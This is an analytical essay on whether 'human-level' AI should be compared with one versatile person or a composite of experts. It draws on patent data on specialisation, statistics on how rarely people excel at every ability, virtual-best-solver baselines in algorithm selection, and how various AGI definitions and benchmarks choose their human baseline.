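# One Versatile Person or a Composite of Experts: Whom Should "Human-Level" AI Be Compared With?

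## What can "as good as a human" mean when people specialise?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with broad, human-level cognitive ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined it again in 2001. Writers have since defined AGI in many ways, most of them based on human ability. Roughly, a system counts as AGI when it can do what a human can do.

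Patent lawyers and mathematicians can each do work that the other cannot. So "what a human can do" doesn't specify which human is meant, or whether it has to be the same human for every task. An AI that matches a different specialist at each task has to be good at far more things than an AI that matches one person across all tasks.

AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, faced this problem when it tried to define "human-level AI", which it took to mean AI able to reproduce approximately everything a human can do. Some of the ambiguities it listed concern cost, such as whether a system counts if it does one person's work for ten billion dollars a year. Others concern the variety of mental skills. If the machine must be at least as good as a human at each skill, the first machine to pass will be much better than a human at many of them. The looser reading is "competitive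 with a human", with some superhuman talents and some gaps, but AI Impacts found that hard to define usefully, since a company may already pay more for a microscope than for an employee.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) is more critical, arguing that people vary so much in culture, education and access to tools that performing "at the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point. This is a fair objection to the phrase on its own, but it is much weaker once a writer specifies which human they mean, as the other terms are meant to do.

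A domain is a field or type of task that evaluators score separately, such as contract law or organic chemistry. A capability profile is the list of a person's or a system's scores, one for each domain. The human baseline is the human test score that evaluators compare with the AI's, and someone has to choose the people who produce it. Burnell and colleagues would test a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that many researchers use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers. They propose grading tasks by the share of the world's population that would succeed. On a scale with base 10, a task that one person in a thousand can do is at level 3. At least in principle, this settles which people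 to compare the AI with, but not whether the same people reach level 3 in both law and chemistry.

### Four comparators

Suppose someone asks a system to draft a contract, prove a lemma (a small result used to prove a bigger theorem) and plan a chemistry experiment. The contract is about as good as one by a general-practice lawyer, though a specialist would have caught a badly worded liability clause. The proof is as good as one by a leading mathematician in that area. The experimental plan contains a reasonable idea but lacks a control that any working chemist would include.

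Under the single-person standard, evaluators compare the AI with one real or typical person across all domains, including those where that person is weak. The result depends heavily on who that person is. A typical adult would do worse than the system on all three tasks. A working chemist would plan a better experiment than the system but do worse on the contract and the lemma, so evaluators would have to decide whether the system's two wins outweigh its one loss.

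The broadly competent composite is an imaginary human who is competent, though not the best, in every domain. This person would draft much the same contract as the system, write a weaker proof of the lemma, if any, and plan a sound chemistry experiment. The system falls short of this composite only on chemistry. The expert composite is an imaginary human who is as skilled in each domain as a top specialist in it. The system falls short of this composite on the contract as well, and matches it only on the lemma.

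The team standard compares the system with real experts working together, including the benefits and difficulties of coordination. If the three tasks are unrelated, a lawyer, a mathematician and a chemist will do one each, and the result will look like the expert composite's. Coordination matters if the tasks belong to one project, where the lemma bounds the error in the experiment's measurements and the contract licenses whatever the experiment produces. The chemist can then tell the mathematician that an assumption does not hold in the experiment. The experts can also misunderstand each other, or the chemist and mathematician can spend a week waiting for the lawyer. Separate scores for the three tasks would not measure these effects, so the system would have to attempt the whole project.

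All of these comparators are in use, sometimes side by side. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at about the level of a single median human, and "superintelligence" for one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually everything. It places a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks somewhere between the two. Its standard for superintelligence is the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, which leaves out much of the difficulty real groups have in coordinating.

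Composites also appear in ordinary test design. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design research experiments, recruited 24 people with experience related to its tasks, had at least two of them attempt each task, and used the best attempt on each as the expert baseline. The top of its scale therefore combines the work of several people.

### Why expertise does not pile up in one person

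The gap between these comparators would be much smaller if one person could be a leading lawyer, mathematician and chemist at once. Economist Benjamin Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009) offers an explanation for why this does not happen. People are born knowing very little and learn at a limited rate, and a trained mind cannot be transferred to someone else as a factory can. Meanwhile the stock of knowledge grows, so each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. A would-be inventor can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by specialising more narrowly and relying on colleagues for the rest.

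Jones models this by picturing the knowledge behind a technology, such as aircraft, as a circle with a circumference of 1. Each inventor masters a fraction *b* of the circle, so covering all of it takes a team of 1/*b* people, rounded up. If the knowledge has depth *D*, each inventor has to learn an amount *b* × *D*. In the model, people move into better-paid fields until all fields pay the same, and it is then worth studying the same total amount in every field. Since *b* × *D* is therefore fixed, inventors in a field twice as deep each cover half as much of the circle. If two inventors can cover the circle in one field by mastering half each, a field twice as deep needs a team of four, each mastering a quarter.

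Jones checked the idea against United States patents granted up to 1999, using names of inventors that the records supply from 1975 onwards. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, and it rose in every one of 36 technological categories. The age at which people first patented something went up by about 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between one patent and the next, by about 6% per decade. (Jones looked at solo inventors here because a specialist in a team can move to a new field on a colleague's knowledge.)

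Comparisons between fields suggest the same thing. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, while patents for amusement devices had 1.41. Yet the average age at first patent was about 29 in nearly every category, including nuclear technology and furniture. The model predicts this pattern if people spend similar amounts of time learning and specialise more narrowly in fields where there is more to learn.

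The age figures are the weakest part of Jones's evidence. He got birth dates from a public website that covered only a non-random 7.5% of American inventors. He also counted only first patents within an age window of about ten years, which limits how far the averages could differ, although he reports that other windows give similar results. He grants that each trend could have some other cause, but the two trends together are better evidence. If knowledge were not advancing, longer education ought to make people broader. Inventors were starting later and getting narrower at the same time, which is hard to explain unless there is more to learn.

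In the patent data, how often inventors change field also depends on how finely the fields are divided. Solo inventors changed field between consecutive patents 54% of the time when sorted by the patent office's 414 classes, but only 29% of the time when sorted by six broad categories. Anyone who lists domains for an AI test must also choose how finely to divide them, and a composite of experts in 414 domains is a harder standard to meet than a composite of experts in six.

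Jones uses the microprocessor to show how narrower expertise affects a project. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither of them really knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and by one historian's account he was probably the only person in the world who did. The skills of the composite were divided among the three men.

Research careers also seem to reward specialisation. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, which followed the same researchers over time, found that an increase of one standard deviation in specialisation went with 25.7% more impact per paper, measured in citations. This advantage shrank with experience but never became a disadvantage. The impact of researchers' work drops when they change topic, and drops more the further they move, according to Physics World's *Thinking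 of switching research fields?* (2025). The study behind that report, *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025), found the penalty across fields and career stages, and among people who collaborate. This gives scientists a reason to stay in their field, though the loss of skill may be smaller than the drop in impact, because citations partly measure reputation and newcomers to a field have little of it.

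### Why the question is sharper for AI

People rarely need to choose between the four comparators in everyday life. Clients judge their lawyer against other lawyers and do not expect the lawyer to plan chemistry experiments, but a single AI system takes questions from all fields.

It can do so because the two limits behind Jones's argument, slow learning and knowledge that stays in one head, constrain AI much less. Developers can train one model on the writings of lawyers, mathematicians and chemists. Genewein and colleagues note that current language models can take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet, and that engineers can copy a system, including its memory. Training still takes computing power, which is limited for every developer, but a model does not have to give up ten years of learning chemistry to learn contract law, as a person might.

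AI profiles are very uneven, although one might expect them to be flatter than human ones. This unevenness is commonly called jaggedness. Because people are uneven too, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, use an aggregate of many people as the baseline and call a model jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scores 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 2.29 above and 0.47 above, so it is better on both tasks and less uneven across them.

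Two tasks are only enough to illustrate the method, but they already show the central ambiguity in comparing AI with "a human". Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics baseline as an expert one, while the puzzle baseline comes from ordinary participants. Zero on the profile therefore represents expert performance on one bar and ordinary performance on the other.

AI also has some weaknesses that people seldom have. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on ten components of human cognition worth ten points each. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Apart from patients with severe amnesia, no educated adult has a profile like that. A lawyer who knows no chemistry because she never studied it can usually start learning it, but GPT-5 lacked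 the ability to store new memories, which people rely on to learn a new subject.

People also notice their weak spots and work around them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), a paper on abilities that AI lacks and tests tend to miss, gives the example of a student who procrastinates, gets a D on a midterm and then studies twice as hard. It also warns that human intuition about how ability carries over between tasks goes badly wrong with AI. If we watch a person prove a hard lemma, we can safely assume they will remember the conversation tomorrow, but we can't safely assume this of an AI.

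One finding seems to contradict all this, though it does not establish that AI ability is more uniform than human ability. When psychologists give people a range of mental tests, a single common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, ran the same kind of analysis on 19 AI models and five benchmarks and got 90%. But the calculation compares models with one another, and part of the correlation arises because later models are better than earlier ones at everything. The common factor has also weakened. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from late 2024 on, when developers began to build models specialised in reasoning, though Krakauer had only four models for the later figure. He also rescales each benchmark to the models' own average, so a weakness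 that every model shares, such as a missing long-term memory, would not affect the 90%.

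## How far above any single person does a composite of experts stand?

An expert composite can never have a lower average score than the best individual in the group that supplies its scores. The composite takes the group's best score in each domain, so no member can beat it in any domain, and therefore no member can have a higher average. An individual can equal the composite's average only by coming top, or tying for top, in every domain.

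Suppose Ana, Ben, Chen and an AI system all take tests in law, mathematics and chemistry, and the AI system scores 75 out of 100 on each.

| | Law | Mathematics | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95 | 40 | 45 | 60.0 |
| Ben | 50 | 90 | 40 | 60.0 |
| Chen | 60 | 60 | 65 | 61.7 |
| Composite of the three | 95 | 90 | 65 | 83.3 |
| AI system | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75.0 |

Chen has the highest average of the three people without being outstanding at anything. The composite takes Ana's score in law, Ben's in mathematics and Chen's in chemistry, and its average is 21.7 points higher than Chen's. The AI beats Chen on every test, so its average is higher than any of the three people's, but it is 8.3 points below the composite's.

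It also matters whether the AI has to match the composite on average or in every domain. A system that scored 100, 100 and 60 would average 86.7, above the composite's average, but would fail if it had to match the best person in each domain. A definition of AGI that requires a top expert's skill in every field imposes this stricter requirement.

### Finer domains make a higher composite

Suppose the examiners split chemistry into organic and physical chemistry, each worth half of the chemistry mark. Ana has 80 in organic chemistry and 10 in physical chemistry, Ben has 20 and 60, and Chen has 65 in both. Their chemistry marks are still 45, 40 and 65, so nobody's average changes. But the composite can combine Ana's 80 with Chen's 65 in physical chemistry, which raises its chemistry mark from 65 to 72.5 and its average from 83.3 to 85.8. If the AI gets 75 on both halves, its average is now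 10.8 points below the composite's, though neither the AI nor any of the people has changed.

A split like this can't lower the composite, because the best chemist's average over the two halves is at most the average of the best scores on each half. This assumes the halves together keep the weight chemistry had before. If the examiners gave all four subjects equal weight, chemistry would make up half of the total and the composite would be 82.5.

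There seems to be no natural place to stop splitting knowledge into fields. Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, describe this problem for people who write knowledge tests. A test writer can "zoom in" at any point, from the humanities to the arts, and from there to the history of photography. Some fields, such as bioinformatics, belong to more than one broader field. Steger and colleagues also quote an earlier suggestion that there are probably as many domains of knowledge as there are occupations. So it isn't possible to say how far an AI falls short of "the best human in every field" without first listing the fields.

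In the extreme case, each question counts as its own domain, so the composite gets a question right whenever anyone in the group does. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated one of its human scores for the FrontierMath mathematics competition this way.

### How many people are good at everything?

A standard that sets a minimum for every domain reveals a weak domain that a high average could hide. Such a standard is hard to meet even when the minimum is modest. If ten abilities were independent, a person's chance of being above the median on all of them would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

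Human abilities are not independent, however. In a better model, each of a person's abilities is the sum of a shared component, which helps with everything, and a component specific to that ability. Suppose that all these components are independent draws from the same normal distribution, with a mean of zero. Any two abilities then have a correlation of 0.5. A person is above the median on all ten abilities if every specific component is larger than the negative of the shared component. The negative of the shared component has the same distribution as the specific components, so this happens exactly when it is the smallest of eleven independent draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11.

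Finding the chance of being in the top 1% on all ten requires adding up the chances over all values of the shared component. The result is about 1 in 106,000, or fewer than 80,000 people worldwide.

A system that scores above the median on every cognitive faculty may match far fewer than half of people on all of them at once, because the half it beats at memory need not be the half it beats at reasoning. Burnell and colleagues, whose framework has ten faculties, write that a system above the median on all ten matches at least half of their human sample, which is true of each faculty separately. If the faculties correlate at 0.5, a system just above the median on all ten would match about 1 person in 11 on all ten. Their claim that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone holds up better. In the same model, about 93% of people have no faculty on which they would beat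 it.

The table below repeats the calculation for other correlations. The last two columns compare the person with the best average over ten abilities, out of 1,000 random people, with the composite of all 1,000. Both columns are in standard deviations above the population mean.

| Correlation between any two abilities | Above the median on all ten | In the top 1% on all ten | Best individual average of 1,000 people | Composite of the same 1,000 people |
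|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | about 1 in 54 | about 1 in a billion | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | about 1 in 106,000 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so this is the composite's level in each ability, however strongly the abilities are correlated. People's averages across ten abilities vary less, because strengths and weaknesses partly cancel. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of these averages is 0.74, so the highest average among 1,000 people is about 0.74 × 3.24 = 2.4. This puts the composite 0.8 standard deviations above the best person. At a correlation of 0.2, the gap nearly doubles, to 1.5.

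People who score high on even three traits at once are rare. Gignac (2025), in *The number of exceptional people*, simulated 20 million people with realistic correlations between intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability. About 16% were at or above average on all three traits, just under 1% were at least one standard deviation above average, and only 85 per million were at least two. Gignac is concerned that employers may overestimate how many such candidates exist.

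### Abilities go together more than expertise does

The row of the table that applies depends on whether the domains are general mental abilities or fields of learned expertise. People who are strong in one general ability clearly tend to be strong in others. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *If you are good at one intelligence task*, gave participants random selections from 62 cognitive tests. Of the 1,891 possible pairs of tests, 98% were positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.41.

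Bryan and Mayer (2020) pooled 60 articles on broader abilities, such as short-term memory and visual processing, and found an average correlation of 0.52 to 0.66, depending on the statistical model. These estimates are for underlying abilities and correct for measurement error (*Broad Intelligences Technical Supplement*), which is probably one reason they are higher than the figure from Erceg and colleagues. Correlations for individual pairs of abilities ranged from 0.22 to 0.81, so using 0.5 for every pair is a simplification, but a reasonable one.

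Psychologists still disagree about the cause of these correlations. One theory is that a single general factor affects performance on every test. Another is a network theory, in which abilities help each other grow (a larger vocabulary, for example, helps with reasoning puzzles). Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024) favour taking it seriously in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* The numbers in the table don't depend on which theory is right, because if scores follow a joint normal distribution, the correlations alone determine how many people are above the median on everything.

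Learned knowledge is much less uniform across fields. *Measuring Domain-Specific Knowledge* (Rusche and Ziegler, 2023) tested 1,450 people in Germany on 16 fields, from physics to television. The median correlation between two fields was only 0.19. Chemistry and physics correlated at 0.52, while chemistry and modern literature correlated at 0.01.

Part of this difference comes from the test. Each field had only six to twelve questions, and some of the scores were unreliable, which lowers correlations. The typical reliability was about 0.7, and dividing by that raises the median correlation to roughly 0.27, still less than half of the 0.58 that Bryan and Mayer got from the models they considered most comparable. The questions were also fairly easy, such as the chemical symbol for lithium. Someone can learn facts like that in several fields with little effort, which isn't true of the knowledge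 a working chemist needs. For expertise, then, the row for 0.2 is probably closer to the truth than the row for 0.5, and the true correlation may be even lower.

*Still spurious* (2025), a comment on research into people's relative strengths, argues that abilities in different fields can be positively correlated across a population even though the fields compete for each person's time. Time and energy are finite, so hours spent practising the violin are not available for long-distance running. But some people have more free time or talent than others, so good violinists can also tend to be good runners, even though each gives up some running to play the violin. Jones's argument about why inventors specialise also relies on this limit on time and energy.

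Correlations may also be weaker among the most able people, which would make all-round experts rarer than the model predicts. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study that split 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by their verbal reasoning scores. A single component accounted for 43.6% of the variation on seven other tests among the low scorers, but 36.2% among the high scorers. This pattern is hard to reproduce, however. According to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, only a little over half of the studies in one meta-analysis directly confirmed it, and the effect does not seem to be strong. The pattern is therefore only a reason to treat 1 in 106,000 as a rough figure.

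### The virtual best solver

Computer scientists have studied the same gap between a composite and the best individual, with programs in place of people. Hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, usually have several competing programs, or solvers, and none is best on every instance of the problem. Researchers on algorithm selection try to build a selector, a program that picks a solver for each instance.

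*ASlib* (2015), a library of test cases for this research, uses two baselines. The single best solver is the one with the best overall performance, and the virtual best solver is an imaginary program that uses the best solver for each instance. If Ana, Ben and Chen were solvers and the three subjects were instances, Chen would be the single best solver and the composite would be the virtual best solver.

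An early version of the idea was an ideal theorem-proving system that could solve any problem that at least one existing system could solve. Sutcliffe and Suttner described it in 2001, according to Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown's *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2016). The name "virtual best solver" for such a system seems to come from a 2009 competition for solvers of logic problems.

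*The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) gives a formula for placing a selector between the single best solver and the virtual best solver. Using scores where lower is better, it divides the difference between the selector's score and the virtual best solver's by the difference between the single best solver's score and the virtual best solver's. The result is 1 for a selector that only matches the single best solver and 0 for a perfect one, so one minus the result is the share of the gap that the selector has closed. On the test scores, the AI in the example has closed (75 − 61.7) / (83.3 − 61.7), or about 62%, of the gap between Chen and the composite. The share falls to 55% after the examiners split chemistry.

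Real selectors often land in this middle region. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) reports a learned selector that closed about 73% of the gap in one test, measured by route length. The best selector closed about 48% when measured by how the solvers ranked against each other with a 60-second limit. Reporting both baselines shows that a selector can beat every individual solver and still fall well short of the virtual best.

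The gap between Chen and the composite is the most that a client could gain by always knowing whom to ask. For algorithms, the survey *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018) notes that choosing a solver for each instance can bring large gains when the solvers have complementary strengths and it takes little computation to tell which solver suits which instance.

Unlike an AI system, a selector can never beat the virtual best solver, because it can only pass on what its solvers produce. An AI system does not answer by choosing among Ana, Ben and Chen, so it can outperform the best of them, as it already does at chemistry in the example.

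The virtual best also depends on the pool it is drawn from. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), a paper on using language models to write solvers, takes the best score on each problem from every method in the comparison, including 64 separate attempts by one model. This prevents a method from looking perfect merely because it beat a few conventional programs. Adding another method or attempt can raise the standard but never lower it. The same is true of adding people to a composite of experts.

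### Taking the best of many scores rewards luck

Some of the composite's lead over the best person comes from luck. The clearest case is a multiple-choice test where every question is its own domain. If 20 people guess at random among four options, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one of them is right, so their composite would get almost full marks even if none of them knew anything.

Longer tests reduce the effect but don't remove it. Suppose ten people take tests in ten domains, and each person's true level is 70 in all of them. Chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 5. The best of ten such scores is 77.7 on average, so the composite will score about that. The best individual average also benefits from luck, but it only reaches about 72.4 because good and bad luck partly cancel over ten tests. An examiner would see a gap of more than five points between the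 composite and the best person, even though everyone is equally good at everything.

Cameron and colleagues found this bias in the usual way of measuring the virtual best solver, which was to run each solver once per instance and take the fastest time. Many solvers make random choices as they work, so the same solver can take a minute on one run and an hour on the next. Cameron and colleagues consider a pool of identical copies of one solver. The virtual best should be no faster than a single copy, because there is nothing to select. But if one copy takes 700 seconds on average, with exponentially distributed run times, the fastest of 20 copies takes 35 seconds on average.

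They then measured the bias on real solvers, running 21 of them 50 times each on 50 randomly generated logic problems. Each run had a limit of 5,000 seconds, and a failed run counted as ten times the limit. The single best solver averaged 21,350 seconds. The virtual best averaged 5,961 seconds calculated the usual way, and 8,367 seconds when they picked the solver with the best average on each problem and used its typical runs. Luck therefore accounted for roughly 15% of the apparent gap. The bias grew with the number of randomised solvers in the pool and shrank as they averaged over more runs.

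Human baselines can have the same bias when they keep only the best attempt at each task, as TasteVal's does. If two people are equally good, the better of their two attempts will be, on average, 0.56 standard deviations above their true level. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the sample maximum as their highest bar, partly because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

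An equivalent of Cameron and colleagues' correction for people would choose each domain's expert using one set of questions, then score that expert on a fresh set. An expert who came first by luck would tend to score lower on the second set. This makes the baseline harder to produce, since the experts have to sit at least two tests. Cameron and colleagues needed nearly eight years of processor time for their repeated runs, and it is much harder to recruit leading mathematicians than to obtain processors.

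## Which definitions of AGI use one person, and which use a composite?

Few people who define AGI say which human they have in mind, but readers can usually work it out by asking three questions. Whose performance sets the standard? Is it the same person for every task, or a different person for each? And must the AI meet the standard in every task, in most tasks, or only on average?

The answer can depend on small differences in wording. In the example with Ana, Ben and Chen, the claim that the AI is better than any human is true of its average score but false subject by subject, because Ana is better at law and Ben at mathematics. An AI that is at least as good as every person at every task has matched the expert composite, even if no one uses that term. It is much easier to be at least as good as one particular person at every task, as the AI is with Chen.

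### Early statements

Many writers quote Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, as predicting in the 1960s that machines would within twenty years be capable of "doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* attributes the quotation to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, while *This week in The History of AI* attributes it to *The New Science of Management Decision*. Despite the singular "a man", the range of work is that of a composite, because the machines would have to do both the surgeon's work and the bricklayer's, and no one person can do all the work that people do. The prediction doesn't specify how well the machines must do this work, or whether one machine must do it all.

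Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had already described a similar range in a 1957 lecture, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). They expected the range of problems that machines could handle to become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This is a composite in breadth, since different people have worked on different problems, but it too doesn't specify how well a machine must handle them.

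In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares the machine with a composite of experts, even though it refers to "any man", because the machine would have to far surpass the best chemist at chemistry and the best lawyer at law.

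Good's high bar makes sense, since he was defining something beyond human level, but his argument requires much less than his definition does. He reasons that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. A machine that far surpassed the best engineers at designing machines could do this too, even if it were very bad at contract law.

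Marvin Minsky of MIT came much closer to a single-person standard. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" within a few years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Minsky later disputed the quotation. One ordinary person could do all these tasks. Two of them are physical, and most later definitions leave out physical tasks. Minsky treated "genius level" as a separate, higher bar, though he thought the machine would need only a few months of teaching itself to reach it.

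The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" mixes the two kinds of standard. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, was writing about arms races. He meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. (Burnell and colleagues leave out "industrial or military" when they quote him, which makes the definition sound broader than it was.)

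Gubrud's comparison with a brain suggests one person, but the part about operations suggests a composite. His examples include organising a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. Different people do these jobs after years of separate training. The AI only has to be good enough to take over each job, so the bar is roughly the broadly competent composite. Gubrud also wrote that the systems need only the competence strictly relevant to their application, so one system could fly the aeroplane and another could run the mine, although both would need general knowledge.

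### Definitions based on work

People who run surveys need a definition of AGI that experts can predict a date for, and they have usually based it on jobs. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers when machines would be able to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". But a typical human can't carry out most professions, so the definition, read literally, would require a machine to perform surgery only as well as someone with no medical training.

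A bar made from the middle score in each subject can be lower than any real person's average. The middle scores of Ana, Ben and Chen are 60 in law, 60 in mathematics and 45 in chemistry, which average 55, while each of the three people averages at least 60. The specialists' high scores are left out because the middle scorer in each subject is usually not the specialist. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of each profession, such as a typical surgeon for surgery. If so, their "typical human" is a broadly competent composite, although the machine has to match it only in most professions.

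The 2016 and 2022 surveys that AI Impacts describes used a stricter wording. They asked respondents to imagine unaided machines that can accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers would adopt. Because the wording says "every task" instead of "most professions", a machine that is worse than human workers at even one relevant task doesn't qualify. A machine that outperformed every worker would also fail if it were too expensive.

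The definition is less clear about which workers the machines have to beat. If they have to beat the ordinary workers who now do each task, the bar is just above the broadly competent composite. If they have to beat every worker, including the best, the bar is above the expert composite. "Machines" is also plural, so a very large collection of specialised programs could in principle meet the definition even if none of them were general.

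OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". METR, which tests AI systems, quotes this wording in *AGI*, its overview of definitions. The humans to outperform are presumably the people paid to do the work, so the standard is a composite of workers. The charter doesn't specify whether the AI has to beat the average accountant or the best one. "Most" could also refer to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the money people earn from them. An AI that did every office job but no building work might pass on one of these measures and fail on another.

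METR uses "AGI" for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work "at an expert level", including complex projects that last for months. For this kind of work, the standard is close to a composite of experts. Because it includes long projects, the definition also excludes a system that can do each step but loses track of the whole.

A few definitions don't compare AI with humans. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered counting a system as AGI if it can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also make billions. They use "Replacement AI" for AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, a separate milestone that may not arrive at the same time as AGI. The condition in the AI Impacts surveys is very similar, so the survey forecasts are not dates for AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define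 it.

### A well-educated adult in ten parts

Hendrycks and colleagues require AGI to equal or surpass "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They say they don't mean "a superhuman aggregate" of everything that well-educated people know and can do. Of the recent definitions with a detailed test, theirs has the strongest claim to be about one person.

To turn this into a score, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on mental tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and many narrower ones, such as spotting a target in a crowded picture. The AI test gives each broad ability 10 points, split among its narrower abilities. For example, reasoning has 4 points for induction, 5 for deduction, planning and theory of mind (working out what others think)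 combined, and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. Graders can use the best tests available at the time and judge the results by hand, so two graders' totals may differ somewhat.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
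| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing account for 17 points of the 30-point improvement. Hearing added another 6, because GPT-4 could not process sound. Memory retrieval scores did not change, and both models got none of the 4 points for accuracy because they often made things up.

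These scores are now old. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI had released newer models by then. The 57% score is for one 2025 model and is a poor guide to how far today's systems are from the bar.

Below 100%, the total works like an average, so a model can make up for poor vision with good mathematics. But Hendrycks and colleagues reserve "AGI" for a score of 100%, which requires full marks in everything. They also warn against relying on the total for lower scores. A system with 90% overall and zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

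A well-educated adult would struggle to get full marks on every part of the test, which includes calculus, musical judgement, keeping a rhythm and recalling text word for word. A historian who has forgotten calculus would lose points, and so would a tone-deaf engineer. Another 3 points are for synthesising images and short videos, which few people could do without equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this in their list of limitations, where they explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested abilities, not just someone with a college degree.

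So the bar is a composite, but a mild one. Suppose that nine out of ten well-educated adults would get full marks for each of the ten broad abilities, and that the abilities correlate at 0.5. In the normal model used earlier, about 60% of those adults would get full marks for all ten. If only half would get full marks for each ability, the figure falls to 1 in 11. Either way, many real people would match the composite, because the test covers abilities that many people share. It doesn't cover the specialist knowledge, such as a patent lawyer's or an organic chemist's, that puts the expert composite beyond any real person.

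Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. This is the most serious gap for the choice between one person and a composite. If a few hundred well-educated adults took the same test, researchers could count how many of them reach 100% without needing a model of correlations.

### Ten percentiles are not one person

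Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind intend their framework to supply that comparison. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition, which is awareness and control of one's own thinking. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The list omits speed because it depends partly on hardware, but Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it too. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score.

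Evaluators would first test the AI on unpublished tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to their representative sample of educated adults. They would calculate what percentage of the sample the AI outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten percentages as a profile.

One advantage of the framework is that everyone in the sample takes every test, so evaluators can see which strengths occur together in the same person. But the profile doesn't use that information, because it compares the AI with the whole sample separately on each faculty.

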